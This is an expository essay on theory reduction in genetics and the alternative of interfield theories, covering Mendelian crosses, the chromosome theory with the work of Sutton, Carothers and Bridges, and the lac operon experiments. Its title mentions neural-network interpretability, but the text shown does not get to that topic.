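# Interfield theories and mechanism discovery as alternatives to theory reduction, from genetics to neural-network interpretability

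## The sciences of heredity and the model of reduction applied to them

Theory reduction is the explanation of one scientific theory by another. On the classic account, the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from those of the reducing theory, given extra premises that connect their vocabularies. Philosophers drew this account from physics, where the motion of molecules explains the gas laws. In the late 1960s the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner applied it to genetics, since biologists had recently found out what genes consist of and how cells use them. Within a few years the attempt ran into difficulties, and two other accounts of how sciences connect developed in its place. One concerns theories that bridge two fields of research, and the other concerns the discovery of mechanisms, which are entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a phenomenon. Both accounts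 rest largely on cases from the study of heredity.

### Genes, chromosomes and a cross in numbers

Gregor Mendel, who bred pea plants in the 1860s, explained his results by supposing that discrete factors pass from parents to offspring. Biologists now call these factors genes, and they call the alternative forms of a gene alleles. A pea plant has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The plant is homozygous for a gene if the two copies are the same allele and heterozygous if they differ. Geneticists distinguish an organism's genotype, which is its genetic make-up, from its phenotype, which is the traits it shows, because plants with different genotypes can look alike. If a heterozygous plant looks like a plant with two copies of one of its alleles, that allele is dominant and the other is recessive.

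Two generalizations are named after Mendel. The law of segregation is that the two alleles of a pair separate when an organism forms gametes (eggs, and sperm or pollen), so each gamete gets one allele and is equally likely to get either. The law of independent assortment is that the allele a gamete gets for one gene does not affect which allele it gets for another.

Take two genes in the pea. Allele A gives round seeds and is dominant over a, which gives wrinkled ones; B gives yellow seeds and is dominant over b, which gives green ones. Cross a true-breeding round yellow plant (AABB) with a wrinkled green one (aabb), and all the offspring are AaBb, round and yellow. Each of these hybrids forms four kinds of gamete, AB, Ab, aB and ab, and each kind has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Crossing two hybrids therefore gives sixteen equally likely combinations:

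| | AB | Ab | aB | ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AB** | round yellow | round yellow | round yellow | round yellow |
| **Ab** | round yellow | round green | round yellow | round green |
| **aB** | round yellow | round yellow | wrinkled yellow | wrinkled yellow |
| **ab** | round yellow | round green | wrinkled yellow | wrinkled green |

Counting the cells gives 9 round yellow, 3 round green, 3 wrinkled yellow and 1 wrinkled green. *Mendel and Molecules* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) recounts that Mendel found roughly these proportions. Segregation and independent assortment fix the proportions of the genotypes. The visible 9:3:3:1 ratio also depends on dominance, which concerns how alleles affect a plant's traits rather than how the plant inherits them.

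Cytologists, who study cells under the microscope, had shown that the cell nucleus contains threadlike bodies called chromosomes, which come in matched pairs, with one member of each pair from each parent. Gametes form through meiosis, a special form of cell division in which a cell copies its chromosomes once and then divides twice, producing four cells that each have one member of every pair. Walter Sutton argued in 1903 that segregation is what one would expect if genes sit on chromosomes.

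Independent assortment holds up less well, because genes close together on one chromosome tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. Matched chromosomes exchange segments during meiosis, which sometimes separates linked genes. If a hybrid has A and B on one chromosome and a and b on its partner, and an exchange separates them in a tenth of gametes, then the gametes are 45% AB, 45% ab, 5% Ab and 5% aB. Crossing two such hybrids produces the four kinds of seed in proportions of about 70:5:5:20, whereas independent assortment would give 56:19:19:6.

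### What molecular biology added

None of this requires knowing what a gene is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics* illustrates this with a fruit fly cross from the laboratory of T. H. Morgan, the founder of classical genetics. Red-eyed females mated with purple-eyed males had only red-eyed offspring. A geneticist explains this by pointing out that every offspring inherited one "red" and one "purple" allele, and that purple is recessive. The geneticist need only assume that some difference in the gene, whatever it is, causes the difference in eye colour.

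Molecular biologists found out what the difference is. Genes are stretches of DNA, a molecule with two long chains of units called nucleotides. Each nucleotide carries one of four bases, and the bases pair in a fixed way across the chains, adenine with thymine and guanine with cytosine. James Watson and Francis Crick published this structure in 1953. Because either chain determines the other, a cell can replicate its genes by separating the chains and building a new partner for each. A cell also uses DNA as a template for making RNA, a related molecule that usually has a single chain. Many RNA molecules serve as templates for proteins. Each run of three RNA bases, called a codon, specifies one amino acid, and the chain of amino acids folds into a protein. Enzymes are proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions. A changed base in DNA can therefore alter an enzyme so that a reaction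 fails and the eye develops a different colour.

The route from DNA to protein is less direct than this sketch suggests. In plants, animals and fungi, the cell cuts pieces out of the RNA before using it and can often splice the rest in more than one way, so one stretch of DNA can yield several proteins.

### Unity by successive reductions

Five years after the discovery of the double helix, Oppenheim and Putnam, in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), cited it as evidence for a thesis about science as a whole. They arranged the objects of science on six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. They called a reduction a micro-reduction when the reducing branch of science deals with the parts of the things the reduced branch studies. Micro-reduction is transitive, since a part of a part is also a part of the whole. If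 theories of cells explain psychology, theories of molecules explain cells and atomic physics explains molecules, then atomic physics has in principle reduced psychology, even though nobody could work out a person's behaviour directly from particles.

Oppenheim and Putnam thought the hypothesis that science can reach this unity was credible enough to work on, though they did not claim to have established it. They rested their case mainly on past successes at each level. For the step from cells to molecules, they cited the decoding, duplication and mutation of genetic information. Duplication was a strong example, but the case for decoding depended largely on future work, because in 1958 nobody knew which bases specified which amino acid.

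Oppenheim and Putnam's list of levels oddly has no separate place for chromosomes, whose behaviour explains both segregation and linkage. Under their rule, a chromosome belongs to the molecular level because it breaks up into molecules and not into cells.

They also used a fairly permissive notion of reduction, which Oppenheim had developed with John Kemeny. The reducing theory must explain every observation that the old theory explained and be at least as well systematized, but it need not contain a counterpart for each of the old theory's terms. A molecular theory that predicted the 9:3:3:1 ratio could meet these conditions without defining "dominant" in molecular terms.

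### Nagel's two conditions

The model of reduction that philosophers applied to biology came from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction* (Winther 2009) describes its two formal conditions. Connectability requires additional assumptions, called bridge statements, that link terms of the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory wherever the reducing theory lacks them. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow deductively from the reducing theory and the bridge statements. Meeting the derivability condition means meeting connectability too, but one can link all the terms and still be unable to deduce the laws.

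The gas laws show how a bridge statement works. For a gas of N tiny molecules moving randomly in a volume V, mechanics gives PV = (2/3)NE, where P is the pressure and E the average kinetic energy of a molecule. Temperature does not appear in that equation, so a law about temperature cannot be derived from it alone. Adding the bridge statement E = (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k a constant, gives the ideal gas law, PV = NkT. Even in this standard example, physicists get the exact law only by making idealizing assumptions about the molecules, as Kitcher (1984) points out in *1953 and all That. A Tale of Two Sciences*.

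Kitcher also spelled out what the same treatment of genetics presupposes. Classical genetics must contain general laws about the transmission of genes. Bridge statements must connect words such as "gene" and "dominant" with molecular vocabulary. And the derivation must explain why the laws hold, to the extent that they do. For the law of segregation it would have to look something like this:

1. *Molecular premises.* Before meiosis, enzymes copy both DNA molecules of a matched pair without changing their base sequences. A series of molecular reactions then delivers one of the four resulting molecules to each of four cells, and the base sequence of a molecule has no effect on its chance of ending up in a working gamete.
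2. *Bridge statements.* Something is a gene if and only if it is a DNA segment of molecular kind G. Two genes are different alleles if and only if they lie at corresponding places on matched DNA molecules and differ in sequence in manner D. "Gamete" and "chromosome" need molecular equivalents as well.
3. *Conditions of the case.* The organism has one A and one a. No mutation occurs, and no molecule goes astray during the divisions.
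4. *Conclusion.* Each gamete carries either A or a, with a probability of 1/2 for each.

The arithmetic is trivial, since copying turns one A and one a into two of each, and two cells out of four is a half. The difficulty lies in the other lines. Nobody in the 1960s had a purely molecular description of meiosis, so in practice anyone explaining segregation used cytology and talked about chromosomes. G and D are placeholders that still have to be filled in. The conclusion is also not strictly true. Kitcher cites the t-allele in the house mouse, which reaches 95% of the sperm of males that carry one copy. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, so a reductionist who wants true premises has to correct the law before deriving it.

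### Why the genetics case was in trouble by the early 1970s

Schaffner built that correction into the model. In his version, which he developed from 1967 on, the reducing theory, the bridge statements and the conditions of the case together entail a corrected theory that closely resembles the original. This allowed for exceptions like the mouse. But Schaffner was stricter about the bridge statements than Nagel had been in 1961. He wanted each term of the corrected theory to match exactly one term, possibly a complex one, of the reducing theory, and both to refer to the same things.

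David Hull argued in a 1972 paper and a 1974 book that genetics offers no such matches. The clearest case is "dominant". In the pea, the wrinkled allele fails to produce a working version of an enzyme that helps build starch, but one good copy of the gene makes enough of the enzyme for a round seed, so the round allele is dominant. Elsewhere, a mutant allele is dominant because its faulty protein interferes with the protein from the normal copy. Geneticists use the same word for both because it describes only how the heterozygote looks. Sterelny and Griffiths likewise note that the molecular explanation of dominance varies from case to case. Schaffner did propose a bridge statement for "dominance", in terms of DNA sequences, amino-acid sequences and chemical causation, but Hull complained that Schaffner had supplied practically no others.

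The term "gene" is hardly easier. Morgan's school treated the gene as a single unit of transmission, mutation, recombination and function. Molecular biologists found that these units can differ in size. A mutation can change a single base, while three bases specify an amino acid and a far longer stretch specifies a protein. There is also a mismatch in the other direction, because splicing allows the same DNA to contribute to different products and so to different traits.

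The argument over genetics was about how two theories relate, and nobody in the dispute denied that genes consist of DNA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* likewise treats reductionism as independent of any particular view about what exists. The objections also don't show that any single instance of dominance lacks a molecular explanation, and a defender could reply, as Michael Ruse did on Schaffner's behalf, that the bridge statements could still be found. But a list of molecular arrangements that grows with each new case does not connect the two theories the way E = (3/2)kT does for gases. Winther thinks the problem runs deeper than a shortage of examples, because no neat molecular formula fits the classical concept of dominance as geneticists used it. One can trim the concept until such a formula fits, but the trimmed theory is then no longer close to the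 genetics that was supposed to be reduced.

Kitcher later objected that classical genetics contains hardly any general laws for a reductionist to derive, though its papers and textbooks contain a great deal about particular genes in particular organisms. Mendel's second law is the obvious candidate, but geneticists stopped needing it once they could work out from the chromosomes what the gametes would be, as in the 70:5:5:20 cross above.

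In 1974 Schaffner himself conceded another point, arguing that reduction had been peripheral to the development of molecular biology. Schaffner (1976), in *Reductionism in Biology*, repeated that a research programme built on his model would not represent advances such as the Watson–Crick model of DNA. He kept his model, now presenting it as "an ideal standard for accomplished reductions", and still expected detailed work on biological systems to agree with it in the long run. This left open how geneticists, cytologists and biochemists had solved one another's problems in the meantime. Kitcher answered in 1984 that molecular genetics extends the explanations of the classical theory. Darden and Maull (1977), in *Interfield Theories*, had already turned from the derivation of theories to the relations between fields.

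## 1977: how the chromosome theory joined genetics and cytology

Darden and Maull thought Nagel had confused branches of science with theories, because he wrote about reducing one branch to another but defined reduction as a relation between theories. They called an area of research, such as cytology or genetics, a field. A field may contain one theory, several competing theories or none. An intrafield theory, such as Morgan's theory of the gene, belongs to a single field. An interfield theory explains how the things studied in one field relate to those studied in another. Their first example was the chromosome theory of Mendelian heredity, according to which genes lie in or on the chromosomes.

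### What a field consists of

A field has a central problem and a domain, the set of items that researchers take to be facts bearing on that problem. It also has techniques, along with explanatory goals that give researchers an idea of what a solution should look like. Sometimes it has concepts, laws and theories that address the problem. Most fields develop a special vocabulary.

| | Cytology | Genetics | Biochemistry |
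|---|---|---|---|
| **Central problem** | At first, what the basic units of organisms are; later, what kinds of cells and cell parts exist and what they do | Why traits show the patterns of inheritance they do | How the molecules of a cell interact with each other and their surroundings |
| **Domain** | Cells and the structures inside them | Inherited differences and the patterns in which they recur | The molecules and their interactions |
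| **Main technique** | Microscopy | Artificial breeding | Reproducing a cell's reactions in a test tube |
| **Some special terms** | mitosis, karyotype | test cross, locus | ligase, respiratory quotient |

Many early geneticists, though not all, sought to explain heredity with a theory of its material units. A field's domain can grow as the field solves its problems. Once geneticists had confirmed Mendel's laws and learned where they hold, the laws became part of what a theory had to explain. The same happened in biochemistry with the Krebs cycle, a loop of reactions that cells use to extract energy.

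The elements of a field can exist separately for a long time before anyone puts them together. Mendel had the problem, the technique and a law in the 1860s, but he started no continuing line of research. Darden and Maull therefore place the start of genetics between 1900 and 1905, when Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns rediscovered Mendel's results and William Bateson promoted Mendel's experimental approach. Darden and Maull give no rule for telling a field from a subfield. They think how finely to divide science into fields depends on the period and the question, so a historian of the nineteenth century might treat all of biology as one field.

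One field cannot be deduced from another, because only statements can be deduced, and a field also includes techniques, such as crossing flies, and goals, such as finding the material units of heredity. This point has limited force against Nagel, who could accept it and reply that his account concerned only laws and theories. Darden and Maull took no stand on whether a theory in one field might sometimes follow from a theory in another. Their case depends on their examples, and on whether deduction captures what the scientists achieved in them.

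### When interfield theories arise and what they are for

Darden and Maull list four ways in which fields may relate, without claiming that the list is complete:

- *Physical location.* One field locates something that another field has postulated, as cytology did for genes.
- *Physical nature.* One field finds out what a postulated thing is made of. Biochemists did this for the repressor, a substance that geneticists had inferred from the way bacteria switch genes off.
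- *Structure and function.* One field studies the structure of something whose function the other studies. Physical chemists work out the shape of molecules whose activity biochemists describe.
- *Cause and effect.* Things postulated in one field cause effects that the other field investigates.

The categories overlap, since a molecule's structure may also cause its behaviour. A relation can become more specific over time. The claim that genes are "in or on the chromosomes" describes their location, and Morgan's group later settled on "in", which makes a gene part of a chromosome.

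An interfield theory is likely to appear when background knowledge already connects two fields, researchers in both want to explain aspects of the same phenomenon, and those in one field have questions about it that they cannot answer with that field's techniques and concepts. "The same phenomenon" means only that the scientists had good reasons to think they were studying the same thing.

Once researchers have such a theory, it can serve them in five ways, though not every interfield theory does all five:

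1. It gives them an account of how the two fields relate.
2. It answers questions that arose in one field and that its own methods could not settle.
3. It draws their attention to known facts that they had neglected.
4. It lets them predict new facts for one or both fields.
5. It opens new lines of research, which may lead to a further interfield theory.

### What Sutton and Boveri put together

By 1900 many cytologists thought that the chromosomes were the likely site of the hereditary material. Sutton's *On the Morphology of the Chromosome Group in Brachystola Magna* (1902) added detail from dividing cells of the lubber grasshopper. The cells that give rise to sperm had 23 chromosomes. One, the "accessory", now called the X chromosome, behaved unlike the rest. The other 22 came in eleven sizes, two of each. They joined into eleven double chromosomes and later separated, so that each sperm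 got one of every size. Sutton recognized the same series in eleven consecutive generations of cells, and he inferred that each chromosome persists even through the short intervals when he could not see its boundaries. Cells from the ovary had the same series. If eggs form in the same way as sperm, fertilization restores the pairs, with one member from each parent. He ended by suggesting that this pairing and separation might be the physical basis of Mendel's law.

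The German zoologist Theodor Boveri had meanwhile shown that chromosomes differ in what they do. He worked with sea urchin eggs whose abnormal divisions distributed the chromosomes irregularly (Vicedo 1990, *The Chromosome Theory of Mendelian Inheritance*). The embryos developed abnormally, and Boveri concluded that each chromosome has its own qualities and that normal development needs a complete set.

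In 1903 and 1904 Sutton and Boveri independently noticed how closely these findings matched the results of breeding:

| | Genes, inferred from crosses | Chromosomes, seen under the microscope |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuality** | A recessive allele hidden in a hybrid reappears unchanged in later generations | A chromosome keeps its characteristic size and form through successive cell divisions |
| **Pairs** | An organism has two alleles of each gene, one from each parent | A body cell has two chromosomes of each ordinary kind, one from each parent |
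| **Separation** | The two alleles separate, and each gamete gets one | The two chromosomes separate, and each gamete gets one |

Each field also had a question it could not answer alone. Geneticists could not find out where genes are, because crosses give no information about physical location. Cytologists could see the chromosomes but could not tell what any one of them contributed to a particular trait. Boveri's method was too coarse for that, since losing a whole chromosome changed many characters at once. If genes lie in or on the chromosomes, both questions have at least a partial answer.

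The theory also explains the parallels between genes and chromosomes. Darden and Maull reason that parts can be expected to share at least some properties of their wholes. That general principle is loose, but the explanation works without it, because a gene on a chromosome goes wherever the chromosome goes.

The history fits Darden and Maull's three conditions, but the conditions leave out the striking similarity between the two sets of findings, which Darden and Maull considered more important in this case. Two fields can share a phenomenon and have unanswered questions for decades without anyone knowing which relation to propose. Sutton and Boveri knew what to look for because of these parallels.

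### From genes to chromosomes

According to Sutton, cytologists had believed that the chromosomes an animal gets from its mother and those it gets from its father separate as two whole sets when gametes form. The pea cross from the previous section shows why this cannot be right if the genes are on the chromosomes. The hybrid AaBb got A and B from one parent and a and b from the other. If the sets stayed whole, it could form only AB and ab gametes. Crossing two such hybrids would then give three round yellow seeds to one wrinkled green, and no round green or wrinkled yellow seeds. Breeders had found all four kinds, in a ratio of 9:3:3:1. Sutton concluded that each pair of chromosomes must line up and separate independently of the other pairs.

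With n pairs of chromosomes, independent separation allows 2ⁿ combinations of maternal and paternal chromosomes in a gamete. The fruit fly *Drosophila* has four pairs, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations if the chromosomes stay intact. If the maternal and paternal sets each stay together, only two of these are possible, the all-maternal and the all-paternal. Under Sutton's hypothesis, those two make up one gamete in eight.

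Nobody could check this directly in 1903, because the two members of a pair normally look alike. E. Eleanor Carothers, a zoologist at the University of Pennsylvania, solved this problem in 1913 by using grasshoppers that had one visibly unequal pair. She restated the design and the result in *The Segregation and Recombination of Homologous Chromosomes as Found in Two Genera*, published in 1917. The accessory chromosome has no partner in a male and passes undivided into one of the two cells that the first division of meiosis produces. The unequal partners separate at the same division, so an observer can see which of them goes with the accessory. In the 300 cells Carothers counted, the larger partner went with the accessory in 154 (51.3%) and the smaller in 146 (48.7%). A fair coin tossed 300 times gives a split at least this uneven about two times in three.

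An even split has another possible explanation if the cells come from several animals. A male gets his accessory chromosome from his mother. If maternal sets stayed whole, the accessory would always go with the same partner of a given pair within one male. That partner would vary between males, so a pooled count could still come out even. In her 1917 study, Carothers described two males with three pairs in which one partner was V-shaped and the other a rod. In her drawings of eight cells from one of these males, the V-shaped partner of the smallest pair went with the accessory in three cells and the other way in five, so both arrangements occur in a single animal.

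Three such pairs and the accessory make sixteen possible combinations, the same number as in *Drosophila*. Carothers drew 100 dividing cells from the two males, representing 200 daughter cells. By chance, the accessory and the smallest pair's V-shaped partner should occur together in 50 of these, and she found 46. The V-shaped partners of the other two pairs should also occur together in 50, and she found 47. She expected all four together in 12.5 cells and found 8, which is low but within the range of chance for a sample of this size.

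Carothers also examined the smallest pair in 62 wild-caught males. Both chromosomes were V-shaped in 13 males, one was V-shaped and the other a rod in 31, and both were rods in 18. She pointed out that this is close to the 1:2:1 ratio expected on Mendelian principles if the two forms are equally common and the animals mate at random. V-shaped chromosomes actually made up 46% of the total, so random mating would give 13.1, 30.8 and 18.1, which is an even closer match. Carothers had bred no animals, and she noted that only breeding could demonstrate that the forms recombine in this way. But the chromosomes occurred in the proportions that geneticists had learned to expect of alleles.

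Carothers's colleague David Wenrich found that mismatched partners join up before division in the same way as matched ones, which suggests that these odd pairs are a fair guide to ordinary ones. He also counted 472 cells in another grasshopper, with a similar result, and a Romanian zoologist, Dimitrie Voinov, reported the same for the mole cricket.

### From chromosomes to genes

The inference in the other direction came from counting. Organisms have few chromosomes and many genes, so some genes must share a chromosome. Sutton and Boveri both predicted that such genes would be linked. *Drosophila* has four pairs of chromosomes, so any five genes must include at least two on the same pair. Morgan's group eventually reported at least 25 places where mutations affect eye colour, so at least one pair must carry seven or more of them. A fly heterozygous for 25 genes could form 2²⁵, or about 33.5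 million, kinds of gamete if the genes assorted independently, but only sixteen if they sat on four pairs of chromosomes that could not break.

Geneticists did find linked genes. Russell (1930), in *The Interpretation of Development and Heredity*, quotes a summary in which the cytologist E. B. Wilson noted that *Drosophila* has as many linkage groups as it has chromosomes in a gamete. This comparison put the theory at some risk, because if a fifth group of genes had assorted independently of the other four, there would have been no chromosome to carry them.

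Sutton was wrong, however, to claim that all the genes on one chromosome must pass to the offspring together. Morgan found that linked genes sometimes separated, and he looked for the reason in the behavior of paired chromosomes during meiosis, when they wind around each other and appear to cross at points called chiasmata. Cytologists had already seen chiasmata but, according to Darden and Maull, knew of no function for them and had paid them little attention. The Belgian cytologist Frans Alfons Janssens, though, had proposed in 1909 that chromosomes exchange segments there. In 1911 Morgan added a reason from breeding to think that such exchanges happen, since they would explain crossing-over, the separation of linked alleles. Cytologists now needed to investigate what had seemed a minor detail of cell anatomy. Direct evidence that crossing-over goes with a physical exchange came only in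 1931, from maize and fruit flies with visibly abnormal chromosomes.

Morgan's group also used crossing-over to work out the order of genes along a chromosome, which no microscope could show. The farther apart two genes are, the more room there is for a break between them. Suppose that genes A and B separate in 5% of gametes, B and C in 3%, and A and C in 8%. The figures add up if B lies between A and C. The orders the group obtained from such frequencies were linear.

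### Morgan's doubts and Bridges's flies

Morgan doubted all of this at first. In 1909 he complained that Mendelians were inventing factors to fit their results and then explaining the results by those factors. If one factor did not account for a ratio, they postulated two, then three. Vicedo thinks the complaint was justified. Geneticists had introduced genes as whatever produces the ratios, and a hypothesis made to fit the facts gets no support from fitting them. The parallel between genes and chromosomes was more impressive, because cytologists had reached their findings without looking at ratios. But Morgan later recalled that somebody still had to show that the parallel was more than an analogy or a coincidence.

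The X chromosome offered a way to find out, because a female *Drosophila* has two X chromosomes and a male has an X and a Y. Morgan pointed out in *Localization of the hereditary material in the germ cells* (1915) that certain traits follow the known distribution of the X, and that the Y carries nothing that affects them. One such trait is white eyes, which are recessive to red. A white-eyed female crossed with a red-eyed male has white-eyed sons, who got their only X from her, and red-eyed daughters, who also got an X with the dominant allele from their father.

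Occasionally this cross gives a white-eyed daughter or a red-eyed son. Calvin Bridges, a member of Morgan's group, explained these flies in a two-part paper of 1916 whose title called them proof of the chromosome theory. He proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, which he called non-disjunction, so that some of her eggs had two X chromosomes and others had none:

| | Sperm with X (red allele) | Sperm with Y |
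|---|---|---|
| **Normal egg, one X (white allele)** | red-eyed daughter, XX | white-eyed son, XY |
| **Egg with two X chromosomes (white alleles)** | XXX, usually dies | white-eyed daughter, XXY |
| **Egg with no X** | red-eyed son, X alone | Y alone, dies |

Bridges could therefore predict from eye colour what he would see under the microscope. An exceptional daughter should have a Y chromosome, which normal females lack, as well as two X chromosomes from her mother. He examined the cells of such females and found the Y. Three sex chromosomes cannot divide evenly between two cells, so these females should also have exceptional offspring much more often than normal females do. Bridges bred from them and found that they did.

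Bridges's experiment answers Morgan's worry better than the table of parallels can. Two sets of general regularities might agree by accident, or because both depend on some third thing. A rare irregularity in inheritance that appears in the same flies as a rare irregularity in the chromosomes is much harder to dismiss. The experiment also required both fields, because Bridges needed crosses to find the flies and microscopy to examine them. Darden and Maull cite him as one of the most successful practitioners of this combined method. They considered placing him and others like him in a third field, cytogenetics, but found it less cumbersome to speak of two fields with a theory between them.

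### What the theory left open

Bridges had tied the white-eye difference to the X chromosome, but that did not settle what a gene is. In 1930 the British zoologist E. S. Russell still thought the gene was a fiction, though he granted that Mendelian inheritance depends on chromosomes. He argued that breeders observe differences between flies, and that geneticists had turned each difference into a particle. He suggested that the chromosome of a white-eyed fly might instead differ chemically as a whole, much as two molecules can have the same atoms in different arrangements. He also found it incredible that eyes with only two pigments should need 25 or more genes.

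Crossing-over is hard to reconcile with the idea that a mutation changes the chromosome as a whole. If two linked mutations can separate at a steady rate, then each has a place on the chromosome. Russell left crossing-over aside as a detail his purpose did not require. In a footnote he allowed that a change might mainly affect one section of the chromosome, which nearly concedes the point. His scepticism about particles was more reasonable, because locating a gene does not reveal its composition or how it affects an eye. Cytologists and breeders had no way to answer those questions.

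Vicedo values the chromosome theory partly because it limited what geneticists could propose. Before it, they could freely add genes to explain an awkward inheritance ratio. Afterwards, any new gene needed a place on a chromosome and had to move with it. She also describes the outcome as an ontological reduction, since genes turned out to be pieces of chromosomes. Darden and Maull, however, thought it unlikely that anyone would claim that the theory reduces cytology to genetics or genetics to cytology. The two descriptions are compatible, because Vicedo's is about what genes are and Darden and Maull's is about whether one theory can be derived from another.

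But Darden and Maull were too quick to assume that nobody would see a derivation here. A follower of Nagel could treat "genes are parts of chromosomes" as a bridge statement and deduce segregation from the cytology of meiosis, along with a corrected form of independent assortment that applies only to genes on different chromosomes. This is a fair reconstruction of part of what the theory explains, but it accounts less well for the influence of genetics on cytology. The results of crosses led Sutton to correct the cytologists' view of meiosis and led Morgan to give chiasmata a role. The deduction takes the correct account of meiosis as a premise, and geneticists had helped to establish that account.

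## The operon and allosteric regulation as links between fields

The chromosome theory located the genes but did not explain how cells control them. All the cells of an animal have the same genes, yet a nerve cell and a liver cell make different proteins. Darden and Maull took their other two examples from work on this problem. The operon theory connects genetics with biochemistry, and the theory of allosteric regulation connects biochemistry with physical chemistry. Both look more like reductions than the chromosome theory does, so they are a harder test of the claim that interfield theories differ in kind from reductions.

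### How the lac operon works

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, but it makes large amounts of the necessary enzyme only when lactose is present. Of three neighbouring genes, z specifies β-galactosidase, an enzyme that splits lactose, y specifies permease, which lets lactose into the cell, and the third specifies an enzyme that matters little here. These genes and the operator, a short stretch of DNA beside them, form the lac operon. A separate gene, i, specifies a protein called the repressor.

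Without lactose, the operon is repressed:

1. The cell makes a little repressor from the i gene all the time.
2. The repressor binds to the operator.
3. While it sits there, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA cannot copy the three genes.
4. The cell makes very little of the three proteins.

When lactose arrives, it induces the operon:

1. Some lactose enters through the few permease molecules already present, and β-galactosidase converts part of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
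2. Allolactose binds to the repressor, which changes shape and lets go of the operator.
3. The cell copies the three genes into messenger RNA and makes the proteins from it.
4. Once the lactose has run out, the allolactose disappears too, and the repressor binds to the operator again.

The switch works only because repression is incomplete. *A single mutation in the core domain of the lac repressor* explains that a cell still makes a few molecules of each protein when the operon is repressed. Without them, lactose could not enter the cell or be converted to allolactose. Glucose also keeps the operon's expression low, so lactose has its full effect only when glucose is absent.

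### The experiment of 1959

Mishra recounts in *The Genetic Control and Cytoplasmic Expression of 'Inducibility'* that many scientists once thought a sugar moulds an existing protein into the enzyme that digests it. By the late 1950s geneticists had a mutation that suggested a different explanation. Bacteria with the allele i⁻ make β-galactosidase whether or not an inducer (a substance that switches the operon on) is present. The i gene is distinct from the z gene, so a change in one gene was affecting the use of another.

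Monod at first supposed that this happens because i⁻ cells produce an inducer of their own. Alternatively, normal cells might produce something that blocks the z gene, and i⁻ cells lack it. A cell with both alleles should make the enzyme constantly if i⁻ produces an inducer, but only when given an inducer if i⁺ produces a blocking substance.

Arthur Pardee, François Jacob and Jacques Monod created such cells at the Pasteur Institute in Paris by mating bacteria. A donor bacterium passes DNA to a recipient but almost none of its cytoplasm, which contains the cell's proteins. In the main cross, done without inducer, the donors were i⁺z⁺ and the recipients i⁻z⁻. Neither strain could make working enzyme alone, because the donors were repressed and the recipients had a defective z gene. Memorial University's *PAJAMO Experiment* explains that only the donors were sensitive to the antibiotic streptomycin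 and the virus T6, which let the experimenters measure synthesis in the recipients alone.

The recipients began to make β-galactosidase within minutes of receiving the z⁺ gene. Synthesis continued at a steady rate for about an hour and then stopped. Adding an inducer started it again. In the reverse cross, with i⁻z⁻ donors and i⁺z⁺ recipients, no enzyme appeared without an inducer.

Both crosses produce cells with the same four alleles, so the alleles alone cannot explain why one began making enzyme and the other did not. The cells differed in their cytoplasm, which came from the recipient. An i⁻ recipient contains no blocking substance, so the z⁺ gene works as soon as it arrives. The i⁺ gene that arrived with it then produces the substance, which builds up until it shuts z⁺ down. An i⁺ recipient contains the substance from the start, so it makes no enzyme. With an internal inducer, synthesis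 would never have stopped in the first cross and would have started late in the second. Pardee, Jacob and Monod concluded that the i gene acts through a substance in the cytoplasm, the repressor.

### A site that makes no product

In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) asked what the repressor acts on. Because one regulatory gene controlled several neighbouring genes together, they proposed that the repressor controls them all through a single adjacent site, the operator. This led to the prediction that a mutation that stops the operator from responding to the repressor should leave only the genes on the same piece of DNA permanently on. The effect should be limited to that DNA because the operator makes no product that could travel through the cell, unlike the regulatory gene, whose repressor can reach any operator.

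They tested the prediction in bacteria with a second copy of the lac region on a separate piece of DNA. Some defective z alleles still produce an inactive protein that antibodies can detect, so they could measure how much protein each copy of the gene produced. In the table, oᶜ stands for a faulty operator. The first row is a comparison case with two normal operators and one faulty i gene.

| First copy | Second copy | Working enzyme without inducer? | Explanation |
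|---|---|---|---|
| i⁻ o⁺ z⁺ | i⁺ o⁺ z⁻ | No | Repressor from the second copy blocks both operators |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁺ | i⁺ o⁺ z⁻ | Yes, in part | The faulty operator lies beside the working z gene |
| i⁺ oᶜ z⁻ | i⁺ o⁺ z⁺ | No | The faulty operator lies beside the defective z gene |

The last two rows matter most because the cells contain the same alleles in different arrangements. The comparison is strong evidence for a controlling site, and it came almost entirely from genetics. The protein measurements required biochemistry, but nobody had yet seen or purified a repressor or an operator. Jacob and colleagues could not say whether the repressor acts on the DNA or on some copy of it in the cytoplasm.

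### What the repressor consists of

The crosses also did not show whether the repressor is RNA or protein. Jacob and Monod at first favoured RNA. According to *Repressor and Its Action*, they relied on reports that cells keep making repressor in the presence of drugs that block protein synthesis.

Darden and Maull present the repressor's physical nature as a question that genetic studies raised and biochemistry answered. Biochemistry did supply the final proof, but genetics came closer to the answer than they suggest. A nonsense mutation turns a codon into a stop signal, so the cell breaks off the protein at that point. A suppressor, which is a second mutation elsewhere, lets the cell read past the signal. By 1966 geneticists had found nonsense mutations in the i gene and had restored the repressor with suppressors. Because suppressors act on the making of proteins, the i gene's product had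 to be a protein. This genetic argument depended on what biochemists had discovered about codons.

The protein was difficult to isolate. Mark Ptashne, who was then pursuing the repressor of a bacterial virus, gave two reasons in *Irrepressible*, an interview with Gitschier. Cells probably contained extremely few repressor molecules, and there was no enzymatic assay, because a repressor does not speed up a reaction that a chemist could measure.

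Gilbert and Müller-Hill (1966), in *Isolation of the Lac Repressor*, isolated the repressor by using a property that the operon theory predicted. If an inducer works by binding to the repressor, a radioactive inducer should stick to it. They used IPTG, a synthetic compound that induces the operon but that the cell does not break down. They put cell extract in a sac whose membrane let IPTG through but kept proteins in. Any extra radioactivity inside the sac came from IPTG that had bound to something too large to escape. They tracked this radioactivity to purify the protein that bound the IPTG. EcoliWiki's *Number of molecules per cell* gives their estimate as 8 to 12 repressors per cell, each made of four subunits.

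Bacteria with mutations in the i gene had either no such protein or an impaired one, as the theory also predicted. In 1967 Gilbert and Müller-Hill showed that the repressor binds to DNA containing the lac operator and that IPTG releases it. The repressor therefore acts directly on DNA, which settled the question from 1960.

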